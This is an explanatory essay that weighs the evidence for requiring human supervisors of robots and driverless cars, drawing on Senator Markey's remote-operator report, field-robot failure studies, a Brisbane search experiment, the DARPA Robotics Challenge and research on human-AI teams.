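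The text may change often from now on. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 that ordered an update within 90 days and then a review every year. But the phrase about human judgement has support in Congress. Also in June, a Senate committee finished a draft defence bill that would write similar words into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

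### What remote operators of driverless cars do

The United States has no federal standards for the people who remotely help driverless vehicles. In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey sent 14 questions about these workers to seven companies: Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. His office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, presents the answers. Markey is a critic of the industry, and his office quotes only short passages from the companies' letters, but the report compares their practices in unusual detail.

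All the companies use remote operators, who help when a vehicle cannot proceed or cannot determine how to. In this arrangement, called remote assistance, operators give guidance, approvals or clarifications, and generally do not control the steering, brakes or accelerator. For example, if traffic cones leave it unclear which side of a road is open, the car stops and requests help. The operator looks at its camera images and answers, and the car then plans the route and drives it. Tesla also permits teleoperation, in which its operators can take control of a vehicle and drive it at up to 10 miles per hour.

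An operator who responds only to requests is in the loop for the decision about the cones, but doesn't monitor the car for the rest of the journey. This kind of remote assistance therefore doesn't meet the default's requirement for continuous monitoring, and a fully driverless car has nobody on board to supervise it either. Some companies, such as Motional, still typically operate with a person supervising in the vehicle.

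All seven companies refused to disclose how often their operators intervene. This is a serious omission, because a car that needs help once a week and a car that needs it every ten minutes could both be sold as driverless. Markey's office fairly argues that frequent help would undermine the companies' claims about autonomy, but the rate alone could also mislead. A car programmed to be cautious might request help in many harmless situations, while one with overconfident software might seldom request it. The public would learn more if companies also disclosed what the requests were about, whether the car was stationary when it sent them, and how often it rejected the operator's answer. The ratio of operators to cars would give only a rough idea of any of this.

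Waymo is the only one of the seven companies with operators overseas, including in the Philippines. These operators make up half of its remote assistance workforce and must hold a local driving licence but not an American one. Markey's office objects that foreign licensing tests don't cover US road rules. It also worries that foreign laws, rather than US cybersecurity and data-protection requirements, may apply to the operators' work. Waymo's reply addressed communication delay instead, arguing that network quality matters more than physical distance, but its own figures show a longer delay for the overseas staff.

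| Company | Average one-way delay (milliseconds) | Worst case (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 | 500 |
| Waymo, operators in the US | 150 | Not reported |
| Waymo, operators overseas | 250 | Not reported |
| Nuro | 200 | Not reported |
| Motional | 300 from the vehicle, 80 to it | Not reported |
| Zoox | Not reported | 333 |
| Aurora and Tesla | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

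At 30 miles per hour, a car travels about 2 metres in 150 milliseconds and 3.4 metres in 250 milliseconds. The delay occurs in both directions, and the operator needs time to think in between. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established a similar limit for remote assistance.

Remote driving and remote assistance need different limits on delay. Someone steering a moving car needs a current picture at every moment, but someone telling a stopped car which side of the cones to take may spend several seconds deciding, so another tenth of a second adds little. Similarly, people in Ferrell's experiments could work accurately with a three-second delay because the block stayed where it was. Delay becomes dangerous for remote assistance when the scene changes between the question and the answer,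 such as when a cyclist pulls into the gap. Delay figures would matter most for Tesla's remote driving, but Tesla supplied none. Its speed limit helps, since a car at 10 miles per hour moves only about 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds.

Several companies explained that their vehicles often have a fallback state for a lost or slow connection, typically pulling over to the side of the road. Markey's office takes this as an admission that the vehicles depend on their operators. The vehicles clearly need operators to finish some journeys, but they need them for safety only if a car that cannot interpret its situation is sometimes unable to get out of traffic unaided. Markey's office rightly points out that the companies assume it always can.

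### Advice that the car can refuse

All seven companies said that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. Zoox wrote that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk". Waymo wrote that its driving system can reject an operator's suggestions if it "deems it appropriate". This reverses the human-in-the-loop default, in which the person can override the robot. The EU machinery regulation similarly requires a mobile machine to keep performing its safety functions whatever the remote operator commands.

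This arrangement works best when the car can detect the danger itself. If an operator tells it to go ahead while a pedestrian is in front of it, the car can detect the pedestrian and stay stopped. But a car usually requests help because it cannot interpret something, so it has little basis for checking the operator's answer. A Waymo vehicle in Austin passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from an operator.

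## What reasons are given for requiring a human, and do they hold?

The operator in Austin was there to help the car with something it could not interpret, but gave it wrong information. This shows that a person's involvement is not a benefit in itself, though one wrong answer doesn't make remote help a mistake. Anyone who wants to require a person's involvement needs a reason, and engineers, lawmakers and companies mostly give one of four.

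| Reason | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Brittleness | Robots fail in conditions that their designers did not foresee. People can recognise such failures and put them right. | A person should supervise the robot. |
| Complementary abilities | People and machines are good at different things. | A person and a robot together will do better than either alone. |
| Answerability | Someone must answer for any harm. A robot cannot. | A person should be in charge of the robot. |
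| Acceptance | Robots are useful only where the public and workers accept them. People accept a supervised robot more readily. | Companies should keep a supervisor. |

Each argument also depends on a premise that its supporters seldom state, about what the person can actually do once the robot is running.

### Failure in unfamiliar conditions

Engineers call a system brittle if it works well in familiar conditions and fails abruptly in others. At a workshop on drones in US airspace, the engineering professor Mary Cummings described how a few pieces of tape on a stop sign could make a computer-vision system read it as a speed-limit sign. She thought companies could fully automate simple skills and call a person only when something broke. But where uncertainty is likely, "humans must be in the loop", according to the workshop's proceedings, *Man vs. Machine or Man + Machine?* (National Academies,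 2018). *Experimental analysis of a variable autonomy framework* (Chiou, Bieksaite and colleagues, 2016) gives much the same explanation for why people still drove most bomb-disposal, rescue and nuclear robots by hand.

Early field data support the first premise. *How UGVs physically fail in the field* (Carlson and Murphy, 2005) combined ten studies of ground robots in military use or urban search and rescue. One study covered the rescue effort at the World Trade Center, and another followed 13 robots in regular use for two years. On average, the robots ran for 6 to 20 hours between failures. In one military trial, 35 failures occurred in 32 days.

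These averages translate into poor odds for a mission. If failures occur at random at a steady rate, the chance that a robot gets through t hours without one is

P = e^(−t/m)

where m is the mean time between failures. With an m of 6 hours, a robot has about a 15% chance of failing during a one-hour mission and a 74% chance of failing during an eight-hour shift. With an m of 20 hours, the chances are about 5% and 33%. Anyone who sent such a robot into a collapsed building needed help within reach.

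It is less clear whether they needed a supervisor, because that depends on what went wrong. In one of the studies, half the failures came from effectors, the moving parts a robot uses to act on its surroundings. In another, 54% came from the control system. Carlson and Murphy also list short radio range and too little bandwidth for video among the common causes. Someone watching a screen cannot stop a part from breaking, and a lost radio link cuts off the supervisor at the moment of failure.

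Robots often needed repair. In *Analysis of How Mobile Robots Fail in the Field*, a master's thesis on overlapping data, Carlson (2004) found that in two earlier studies, people could repair two-thirds of the failures on the spot. In another study, 94% of failures stopped the robot's work until someone had finished the repair. People also caused some failures, more often through slips, such as pressing the wrong button, than through mistakes, in which someone correctly carries out a bad plan.

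Robots have improved since then. In *Building Forest Inventories with Autonomous Legged Robots* (2025), Mattamala, Chebrolu and colleagues sent a four-legged robot to map trees in Finland, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. The operator marked out a plot, and the robot planned its own route and covered up to a hectare in under 30 minutes. The operator could still interrupt the mission at any time, change the plan and resume.

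*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a run in which 96 robots recorded 9,834 task attempts and suffered 30 faults, or about one for every 330 attempts. Nineteen began with computing or the network and typically lasted 15 minutes, while only nine began with hardware. The count covers breakdowns, so it does not measure how often a working robot got its task wrong, and it is not directly comparable with the older figures.

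Measuring how long a robot can work before it needs a person comes closer to testing the brittleness argument. *Habilis-β* (2026), which presents a control model for robots, describes a test in which the robot repeats a task, typically for an hour, and the experimenters log an intervention whenever the robot exceeds a time limit or someone has to abort the run. An hour of the same task tests endurance well but shows little about how the robot handles surprises. *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (2026) warns that long deployments expose reliability gaps and maintenance burdens that short trials rarely do. It advises teams to log dropped networks, missed docking attempts and the time each recovery takes.

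Better reliability therefore weakens the first premise without refuting it. The second premise, that people can recognise failures and correct them, applies differently depending on whether the robot detects the failure itself. A robot that detects it is stuck can stop and call for help, so it needs an operator on call. A robot that misreads a stop sign doesn't know to call, so only someone already watching could help, and only if they noticed in time. Brittleness is a good reason to have someone available to almost any robot that works in unfamiliar places, but it justifies continuous monitoring only where the robot doesn't detect its own failures and a person has time to correct them.

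### Putting two sets of abilities together

The workshop's steering committee also hoped to combine the computational power of machines with human creativity and inductive reasoning. This is the reasoning behind Fitts's list: a person and a machine have different strengths, so they should do better together than either would alone. But that follows only if each does what they are better at and neither spoils the other's work.

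Suppose a robot and an operator each choose between two routes. The robot is right 90 times in 100, the operator is right 80 times, and their errors are unrelated. At least one of them is right 98 times in 100, so the pair would be right 98 times if every disagreement were settled correctly. If the operator settles disagreements no better than a coin toss, the pair is right only 85 times, which is worse than the robot alone. How well the operator must settle disagreements for the pair to match the robot depends on how often each is wrong and how serious each error is.

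In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) say policymakers fall into the "MABA-MABA trap" when they notice a weakness in a machine and add a person to make up for it, without asking whether the joint system works. The name comes from lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". The joint system can combine the worst of both. For example, a slow person holds up a fast machine, while the machine's speed leaves the person no time to think about the context.

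Two of their examples involve vehicles with people on board rather than robots. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 Max airliners crashed, killing 346 people. Boeing had misled the regulator about an automated flight-control system, so the pilots' training materials did not describe it adequately. Knowing so little about the system, the pilots could hardly use their judgement to complement it.

In 2017, the captain of the destroyer USS John S. McCain switched an error-prone navigation system to manual mode. He did not know that this removed safeguards and let helmsmen accidentally transfer the steering between stations. The screen showed which station was steering, but in type so small that neither helmsman noticed. The ship collided with another vessel, and ten sailors died. Here a person took over from the automation, as the complementarity argument recommends, but the interface made the takeover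 dangerous.

The broadest evidence comes from software. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) summarises Vaccaro and colleagues' review of more than a hundred studies. On average, people working with AI did significantly worse than the better of the two alone. By that measure, combining them worsened results on decisions but improved them on creative tasks. It also worsened results where the AI outperformed the people and improved them where it did not, perhaps because people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI. If robots follow the same pattern, a supervisor who improves a mediocre robot's performance could worsen that of a better robot that replaces it.

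The argument can still hold when the work is well organised. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for software that sorts items into categories. For each item, the software produces a set of categories that very probably includes the right one. If the set has one member, the software acts on it, and if it has several, a person chooses among them. On certain tasks this improved accuracy, because the person decided only the doubtful cases and had fewer wrong categories to choose from.

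Chiou and colleagues tried a similar division of labour with a simulated robot in a maze. Operators could steer with a joystick, click on a destination and let the robot drive there, or switch between the two as they liked. The experimenters corrupted the robot's laser readings in one part of the maze and, in another, distracted the operator with puzzles about rotated shapes. Using data from 23 people, they report that switching can outperform either method alone in various circumstances.

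This supports the idea that a person and a robot can cover for each other, but the conditions in the maze favored it. The experimenters never impaired the robot and the operator in the same place, so whenever one struggled, the other was able to take over. Smoke or a failing radio link could impair both at once. The comparison also leaves out a robot working unsupervised, because an operator picked the destinations even in the autonomous mode.

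### A weak safeguard against none

Defenders of the default can accept all this and still reply that an imperfect supervisor is better than none. Crootof and colleagues give an example from software. Michigan's unemployment agency used a program that accused people of fraud and began to take money from their wages and tax refunds, with no human involvement. A later audit found that 93% of its accusations were wrong. When a person reviewed the cases, 44% were wrong.

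The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so the reviewers may not account for the whole gap. A process that wrongly accuses 440 people in every 1,000 is still a scandal, and the better remedy might have been to withdraw the program. Wilson and colleagues cite the legal scholar Ben Green's warning that oversight rules can make withdrawal less likely, because they let agencies adopt flawed algorithms and avoid accountability for the harm.

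The reply is strongest when the person's role adds little burden and replaces no other safeguard. A stop button on a factory arm meets that standard, because the light curtain works just as well with the button there. The reply is weaker if a manufacturer omits a sensor because an operator will be watching, or if the operator introduces errors of their own. In *Automation Rights*, Lobel (2024) finds it puzzling that lawmakers want to require a human in the loop despite significant evidence that automation works well in high-stakes fields, including transport. If a robot is safer without a supervisor, a rule that keeps it out of service until one is available could cause the harm it was meant to prevent. Whether a given robot is safer that way is an empirical question, and success in one field is weak evidence about another.

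### Someone to answer for harm

The third argument's premises are hard to dispute. If a robot crushes someone's foot, the injured person is entitled to an explanation and perhaps compensation, and the robot can provide neither. But the responsible person need not be an operator, because a robot is a product and its manufacturer or owner can be liable for what it does.

In 2009, Robin Murphy, who co-wrote the 2005 failure study, and David Woods, an automation-safety expert, developed this point by rewriting the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics. Asimov's first law forbids a robot to injure a human, which makes the robot responsible for safety. According to Ohio State University's *Want responsible robotics?*, the new laws put that responsibility on the organisations that develop and deploy robots.

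Murphy and Woods's first law forbids people to deploy a robot unless the combined human-robot system meets the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics. Their second law requires a robot to respond to people according to their roles, so it need not give a passer-by's order the same weight as an operator's. The third gives a robot enough autonomy to protect itself, as long as it can transfer control smoothly. None of these laws requires anybody to watch the robot all the time, and a company can be held responsible for a robot that nobody supervises.

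The operator may be the easiest person to blame for a robot's failure without being the right one. One could object that a company is a poor target for blame, because so many programmers, managers and suppliers contribute to a robot that it may be impossible to say who was at fault, whereas the operator can be identified and was there. But *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares such operators to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. An operator with limited control absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and of the people who built it.

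Her example from aviation shows how rules can produce this result. US regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, with final authority over it. Under the certification standards, an autopilot has worked correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over when something goes wrong. Research shows that people handle such sudden takeovers badly. If a takeover fails, the autopilot has still met its standard, so the pilot is the only part of the system that could have malfunctioned. Elish applies this to the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed 228 people.

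The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 followed a similar course. A relief valve stuck open, and the control room had no direct display of the cooling water level. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks a newspaper blamed "human error" in a front-page headline, although managers had ignored a recurring fault and designers had left out the water-level display. Elish expected driverless cars to create more such cases. She pointed to the safety driver in Uber's 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, whom the local police chief singled out for possible charges within days.

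Elish chose her cases to illustrate an idea, and she studied public perceptions of blame rather than court judgments, so her article cannot establish how often this happens. She also describes an exception from the 1980s, when a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses and the press blamed the computer. The accidents became public only after months of inquiry had traced the fault to the manufacturer, and the technicians could not see the malfunction. Operators seem more likely to be blamed when news spreads quickly and they could see that something was wrong.

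Crootof and colleagues, citing earlier research, write that US judges regularly attribute liability for robot accidents to a human in the loop rather than to the robotic system or the people who designed and deployed it. After the McCain collision, the Navy charged the captain with homicide, but blaming him did little to correct the design of the ship's navigation system. The Navy then committed nearly half a billion dollars to a modified version of the same system for its destroyers.

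The argument from answerability can still justify an operator who has real control. Sterz and colleagues argue that power over the system, knowledge of the situation and self-control are enough to make a person morally responsible. These closely resemble three of the conditions that Faas and colleagues set for effective oversight. Someone with a broken stop button lacks the power, and someone whose job is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander lacks the self-control. A company that wants its operator to answer for harm therefore has to give them a job in which they could have prevented it. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about UK and EU law, warning that failures are often out of the human's control and that the law should avoid making scapegoats.

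Vague language makes it harder to tell which kind of operator a company has. Wilson and colleagues object to "humanwashing", a term modelled on greenwashing, which means using phrases such as "human in the loop" to make a system look good without explaining what the person does. They argue that "loop" has two meanings. Keeping a colleague in the loop means sending them information, usually without expecting them to act, whereas a control loop turns information into action. A company can truthfully say that an employee is in the loop when the employee only receives information, and let customers assume that the employee also acts on it.

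Wilson and colleagues criticize the phrase "human in the loop" as applied to software that makes decisions, such as a program that screens applicants. They accept that robots have a real control loop that can include a person, so their complaint that the metaphor is false does not apply to a teleoperated arm. Their complaint that it is vague does apply, since the phrase could describe someone steering a robot or someone who receives a weekly log of its errors. They support their case with argument and do not count misleading products. They advise asking what effect the person has and what evidence there is for it. Seven driverless-car companies refused to tell Senator Markey how often their operators intervene, so the public could not answer the first question about those cars.

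### Acceptance, appeal and refusal

The fourth argument is that people will tolerate a robot in a hospital corridor or beside them on a production line if they know someone is supervising it. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. Crootof and colleagues cite a study by Martin and Waldman in which people saw legal decisions as less legitimate when AI played a larger part in them, but the source of the data mattered far more than whether a person or a machine made the decision. The findings also may not apply to robots, since making a legal decision is quite unlike carrying laundry.

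A robot may also be able to earn trust by doing its job well, without a human supervisor. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (2026), people watched videos of a robot succeeding, failing, or failing and then succeeding. After each video, they chose between betting on the robot's success and betting on a fair coin. When the robot succeeded immediately after a failure, their confidence in it was as high as if it had never failed. The study did not test supervision, and people watching a video run no risk of injury.

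Workers may have a different reason to want a person involved. Crootof and colleagues call one role for a human in the loop the "warm body", meaning someone whose presence protects a job, whether or not they improve the result. Protecting jobs is a legitimate aim for a trade union or a legislature, but it belongs in a debate about employment. Public acceptance of a robot is worth having only if the supervisor can do what the public believes they can. If a company presents a "warm body" job as a safety measure, people near the robot may take risks that they would otherwise avoid.

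Defenders have a better reply, that a person can hear an appeal. This reason does not depend on accuracy or popularity. If a security robot refuses to let a visitor into a building, a guard who reviews the refusal may be wrong as often as the robot, but the visitor can explain themselves to the guard and ask for reasons. Crootof and colleagues describe this as part of treating people with dignity. EU data protection law gives people a right "to obtain human intervention" in certain automated decisions, but Tech Policy Press' *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* objects that the law contains no guidance on how to judge the quality of the review.

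To appeal, a visitor must be able to reach someone who can reverse the robot's decision, but nobody needs to have watched the robot make that decision. The right to appeal is also of little use against physical harm, because an appeal cannot undo a collision.

A person in the loop can also refuse. In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov received automated warnings of a nuclear attack, judged that the system had malfunctioned, and did not pass them on as real. Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term “Human on the Loop”* (2021) presents this as human judgement averting a possible catastrophe, but notes that Petrov had 30 minutes to decide and the power to override the system. A soldier who must approve an armed robot's target before it fires could refuse in the same way, if they had time to examine the target. When a robot acts in milliseconds, a person can refuse only by not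 switching it on.

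## Do robots perform better with an operator than without one?

If robots are brittle, or if people and robots have complementary abilities, a robot should do better with an operator than without one. Robinson and colleagues tested this by running the same robots on the same task with and without an operator, on rough ground outdoors, in an experiment released in 2022 and published in a journal in 2025. The robots did somewhat better overall with an operator directing them, mainly because the operator could help when they got stuck or overlooked part of the course. On easier ground they did about as well by themselves.

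### Twelve searches in Brisbane

The experiment grew out of four earlier hour-long searches of caves in Queensland. The operator drove robots by hand for less than nine minutes in the four hours. Of the 16 objects that the team reported correctly, the robots detected 14 and the operator found the other two by inspecting the map. Sending robots into new areas led to two additional detections, but all four runs ended with the same score. Because the operators had directed the robots so little, Robinson and colleagues thought the robots might manage without any direction.

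The controlled test used a course with tunnels, ramps, stairs and dead ends at CSIRO's site in Brisbane, with 16 hidden objects. Each search lasted 30 minutes. The usual team was two tracked vehicles and one four-legged Spot robot, with a second Spot in one pair of runs. Over three days, two expert operators each directed three runs. After each run, they watched the robots search the same course without direction. Each condition therefore had six runs and 96 objects to find. Staff changed the layout and moved the objects every day.

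In the directed runs, the operator could drive a robot by hand, give it a waypoint, or change the area it was exploring. In the undirected runs, the operator could do none of these things but still had to confirm the robots' detections before they counted.

| Measure | Directed runs | Undirected runs |
|---|---|---|
| Objects found, out of 96 | 90 | 81 |
| Ground covered (square metres) | 17,714 | 15,937 |
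| Distance travelled by all robots (metres) | 9,455 | 8,324 |
| Average time to first detection | 2 min 24 s | 3 min 2 s |
| Average wait before the operator looked at a detection | 1 min 43 s | 1 min 8 s |
| Average time from looking at it to scoring it | 1 min 41 s | 31 s |
| Safety events | 2 | 3 |

The robots found 11% more objects and covered 11% more ground with direction. Two of the six pairs of runs tied, one at 15 objects and the other at 16, so the whole gap of nine objects came from the other four pairs. Two objects in one undirected run went unscored because they were classified after the 30 minutes were up. Counting them would reduce the gap to seven.

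One of the clearest differences came on the second course, where an obstacle left a gap so narrow that the undirected robots failed to explore the section beyond it, while the directed team got through. The operator who had to watch without intervening thought that a little manual driving or a couple of waypoints would have got the robots exploring again. In the other operator's pair of runs on the same course, the robots covered about as much ground without direction as with it.

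The difference in time also varied. In the first pair of runs, the directed team reached 15 objects eleven and a half minutes sooner than the undirected robots. In the last pair, the undirected robots found all 16 objects four minutes sooner. The operator admitted that "the robots actually covered the course quicker than I did".

### Which inputs helped

The operators drove robots by hand for only about two minutes in an average run. Robinson and colleagues give two figures for manual driving's share of mission time, 7.6% and 1.25%. The robots spent 70% of the time in directed autonomy, following priorities or tasks the operator set.

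The priorities and waypoints that operators set mostly saved time. The robots' software tended to explore every nearby nook before it sent a robot to a large unexplored area, whereas an operator could see from the map that a whole branch of the course was unexplored. Operators described manual driving as a last resort, but it helped with narrow gaps and was sometimes faster, because the software slowed down to plan.

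Operators also improved the score without moving a robot. In the first run, an operator corrected the reported position of at least one object and thought the team could not have scored the point otherwise. The rules for the undirected runs forbade such corrections, even when the robot's own images would have made them possible. Some of the extra objects may therefore have come from better reporting rather than better searching. Robinson and colleagues do not say how many objects each kind of input gained, so we cannot separate the two effects.

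The safety results are too close to show a benefit. In the directed runs, one robot fell into a ditch, and staff stopped another on a steep ramp before it could fall. In the undirected runs, one robot got caught on equipment, one fell, and one pulled on a temporary fence. The difference is a single event, which Robinson and colleagues present as a reduction of about a third. One operator said he would have steered the robot away from the grass before it fell, so it is plausible that direction prevents accidents, but testing this would take many more runs.

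However, operators took longer to look at detections and report them when they directed the robots, presumably because the work kept them busy. In a real search, a photograph of a survivor might wait in the queue while the operator helped a robot through a doorway. Robinson and colleagues suggest giving the operator fewer robots or relieving them of some control tasks so that they can respond faster.

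The operators also rated the directed runs as significantly more demanding, mentally and physically. *Evaluating Variable Autonomy for a Teleoperated Navigation Task in a Habituated Environment* (2025) found a drawback to automation in remote navigation. The control mode that improved efficiency and reduced workload also left operators less aware of the situation.

### How far the result reaches

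Because the directed run always came first, the operator had already seen the course and many of the objects when the undirected run began. This probably helped them confirm detections quickly, so the table may overstate how much directing the robots slows an operator down. The order might also have worsened the undirected robots' performance, if they had developed faults in the first run. Alternating the order would have dealt with both problems.

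Even in the undirected runs, operators confirmed detections and safety observers followed the robots, so the experiment measures the value of directing robots when people already watch them and check their reports. The observers may also have changed the operators' behaviour. One operator said he didn't concentrate much on the robots' safety because he knew others were doing so. An operator with sole responsibility for safety might have prevented more accidents, or found fewer objects while trying to.

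Staff had placed radio relays around the course beforehand, so the operators could usually reach their robots. In a collapsed building, they might lose contact and much of their advantage. But the relays also helped the undirected robots. Their software could not decide where to drop a relay, so without this preparation they would have needed a person to decide for them.

Finally, both operators had taken part in about 100 earlier runs with the system. A fire officer with a day's training might help less, or might intervene at the wrong moments. Six runs per condition with two experts are enough to show that an operator's direction can help these robots, but they give only a rough idea of how much.

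### Operators at the 2015 Robotics Challenge

Robots depended much more heavily on their operators in an older DARPA contest, the Robotics Challenge, which endedPomona, California, in June 2015 with 23 teams. Each robot had an hour to complete eight tasks, such as driving a vehicle, opening a door, turning a valve and cutting a hole in a wall. The operators worked remotely, over a link that DARPA deliberately degraded. According to Robohub's *DARPA Robotics Challenge leaves brilliant PR legacy* (2015), three teams scored all eight points in one of their two runs, and the South Korean team KAIST won by finishing in 44 minutes.

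The DARPA Robotics Challenge had no runs without operators, so it cannot show how well the robots would have done alone. Atkeson, Babu and colleagues write in *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?* that no robot was either fully teleoperated or fully autonomous. When everything went to plan, the operator typically only had to locate objects. If the robot had to turn a valve, for example, the operator marked the valve in a camera image or 3D scan. The software then often refined the position and worked out the valve's size before the robot reached for it.

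Atkeson and colleagues, who had also competed, asked the teams for voluntary reports on what had gone wrong. Operators on all of the top six teams made major errors that led to a fall, a failed task, a long delay or a reset, in which people had to physically help the robot. Atkeson's team had entered the contest believing that the robots were the problem, but left believing that the operators were, because the operators were responsible for both the robots' good performance and many of the failures.

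The operators' haste seems to have contributed to the robots' problems. The operators of CHIMP, a Carnegie Mellon University robot that was not supposed to fall, tried to go as fast as possible. CHIMP fell, and its two runs went very differently. Atkeson's team, which included other Carnegie Mellon researchers, chose not to rush and used almost the whole hour on its first run. Its robot did not fall on either day, but it also froze automatically when it was about to push itself over. Atkeson and colleagues found no evidence that any robot had fallen because it moved too fast, but trying to work quickly had caused trouble for the operators.

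These reports may overstate operator error, because a team might find it easier to admit that someone pressed the wrong button than that its robot was badly designed. But three of the teams, including Atkeson's, also reported software bugs that had caused falls or other problems despite extensive testing.

Operators could also miss what was happening to their robot. IEEE Spectrum reported that one of CHIMP's limbs caught on the vehicle as it climbed out, and that the operators may not have noticed. The robot kept trying and toppled back into the vehicle. It then paused, repositioned itself and got out.

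A robot that waits for instructions can stall or crash when the link to its operator fails. Atkeson and colleagues understood that CHIMP lost contact during the driving task on the second day and crashed the vehicle, though it could easily have stopped or even driven the whole course autonomously. Their own robot lost its link for at least six minutes in front of the stairs, and they thought they could easily have programmed it to start working by itself in such a case.

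### What outside observers saw

For *Analysis of human–robot interaction at the DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals*, Norton, Ober and colleagues (2017) watched 20 of the 23 teams in their control rooms and all 23 robots on the course, so they did not have to rely on the teams' own accounts. They split each task into smaller steps, recorded the attempts, times and critical incidents, and compared these with the way each team controlled its robot. Teams tended to do better if they balanced the operator's abilities with the robot's. It also helped to combine data from several sensors into displays that the operator could view from different angles.

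Boston Engineering (2022), the company that led the observers, later summarised the research and found little correlation between how much autonomy a team used and how well it did. Some successful teams had operators move the robot's hand with a mouse, and others relied more on prepared actions that an operator could start with a click. Its explanation is that good interfaces let operators think about the task instead of about steering the robot.

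Some operators tested a planned movement on a virtual copy of the robot before sending the command, and this habit stood out statistically. Among well-trained teams, those that did this were more than 2.5 times as successful at completing tasks as those that did not. The benefit came from checking a plan before the robot moved, which is different from watching the robot and correcting it during the movement. The local model in Ferrell and Sheridan's 1967 design served much the same purpose.

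Simulating first could still go wrong when the link was slow, because an operator might place the virtual valve in an outdated scan and the real robot would then close its hand beside the valve. Among the teams that the observers rated highly for technique, those that simulated first had both more incidents and more successes.

These are correlations among teams that chose their own robots and methods, so they cannot show what would happen if a given team changed its interface. The robot's body also mattered a great deal. Boston Engineering compared robots on a stable base, such as wheels or tracks, with robots that had to balance. The stable robots completed every step of the door task, and the others completed about 80% of the steps. A robot that can't fall over makes the operator's job easier, so the operator may seem more skilled than they are.

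### Corrections as training data

An operator's help can also be useful later. Engineers can record how a person rescues a failing robot, train the robot on the recording, and then run it without the person.

*ROVE* (2026), by XPENG Robotics and three universities, describes a humanoid robot that was learning, with human help, to erase a whiteboard and to put bread in a toaster. The robot runs a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. One person watches and pauses the robot when it seems about to fail. A second person, wearing a virtual-reality headset, copies the robot's pose as closely as possible, then takes over and finishes the task. The engineers train the next version of the model on the robot's own attempts and on these rescues. Over three rounds, the success rate rose from 45.0% to 80.0% on the whiteboard task and from 56.7% to 86.7% on the toaster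 task.

The corrections varied in quality. The operator took over in an awkward position, close to failure, and with little or no sense of what the robot's hands were touching. Even skilled operators hesitated, pulled the hand back, or needed time to adjust. HG-DAgger, an older method, trains the robot to imitate interventions as if they were all expert work. On both tasks, it produced a robot that did worse than one trained only on ordinary demonstrations. The robot often moved hesitantly, as the operators had.

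*ROVE* addresses this by scoring the recordings. Each step costs one point, and a failure costs 500. The software also deducts 500 at the moment when the operator has finished adjusting to the robot, so that the fumbling before it does not count as part of a good recovery. From these scores the software learns a value, V, for each situation, which estimates the points still to come. It adjusts V to minimise

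L = |τ − 1[e < 0]| × e²

Here e is a target score minus the current estimate V. The target is the points earned over the next few steps plus the estimated value of the situation they lead to. The term 1[e < 0] equals 1 if the target is below the estimate, and 0 otherwise. The engineers choose τ, which sets how optimistic the estimate is. At τ = 0.5, V settles at the average. As τ approaches 1, good results count for more.

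Suppose a robot has nearly dropped the bread, and half of the recordings from that point score −100 while the other half score −500. The average is −300. With τ = 0.9, the estimate is −140, much closer to the better result. A clumsy rescue that scores −200 would beat the average but not the estimate. The software labels each short sequence of actions by whether it should improve on the estimate, and the robot learns from the labelled actions instead of copying them all equally.

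The corrections account for only part of the higher success rates. The training also used the robot's unaided attempts and videos of people, and the researchers found that adding more ordinary demonstrations helped too. However, robots trained only on demonstrations rarely recovered from a failure. The evidence comes from only two tasks on one company's robot.

This kind of human involvement supports having a skilled person present while a robot is learning, but not afterwards, which is a narrower rule than the human-in-the-loop default. Wilson and colleagues accept that training with human feedback forms a real loop, but point out that such loops are not designed to provide oversight. For example, someone who corrected a robot in the laboratory cannot stop it once it is working in a customer's kitchen.

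### Evidence from people working with software

Most experiments that compare a person, a machine and the two together involve software, so they are only indirect evidence about robots. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the review that Wilson and colleagues summarise, combines the results of 106 such experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The tasks included classifying images and spotting fake hotel reviews.

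They measured each difference with Hedges' g, which is the gap between two average scores divided by the scores' typical spread (their standard deviation), with a correction for small samples. A g of 0.5 means the combination scored half a standard deviation better than what it was compared with.

| Comparison | Average g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Combination against the person alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
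| Combination against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Against the better of the two, decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Against the better of the two, creative tasks | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Against the better of the two, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Against the better of the two, where the person was better alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |

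The AI usually helped the person, but the pair usually did worse than the better of the two alone. The gain on creative tasks could be due to chance, because its interval includes zero. The last two rows matter most for deciding whether a machine needs an operator.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, in which the AI was 73% accurate on two tasks. People were 55% accurate at spotting fake hotel reviews on their own and 69% with the AI's help, so the AI did better without them. On pictures of birds, people were 81% accurate on their own and 90% with the AI's help.

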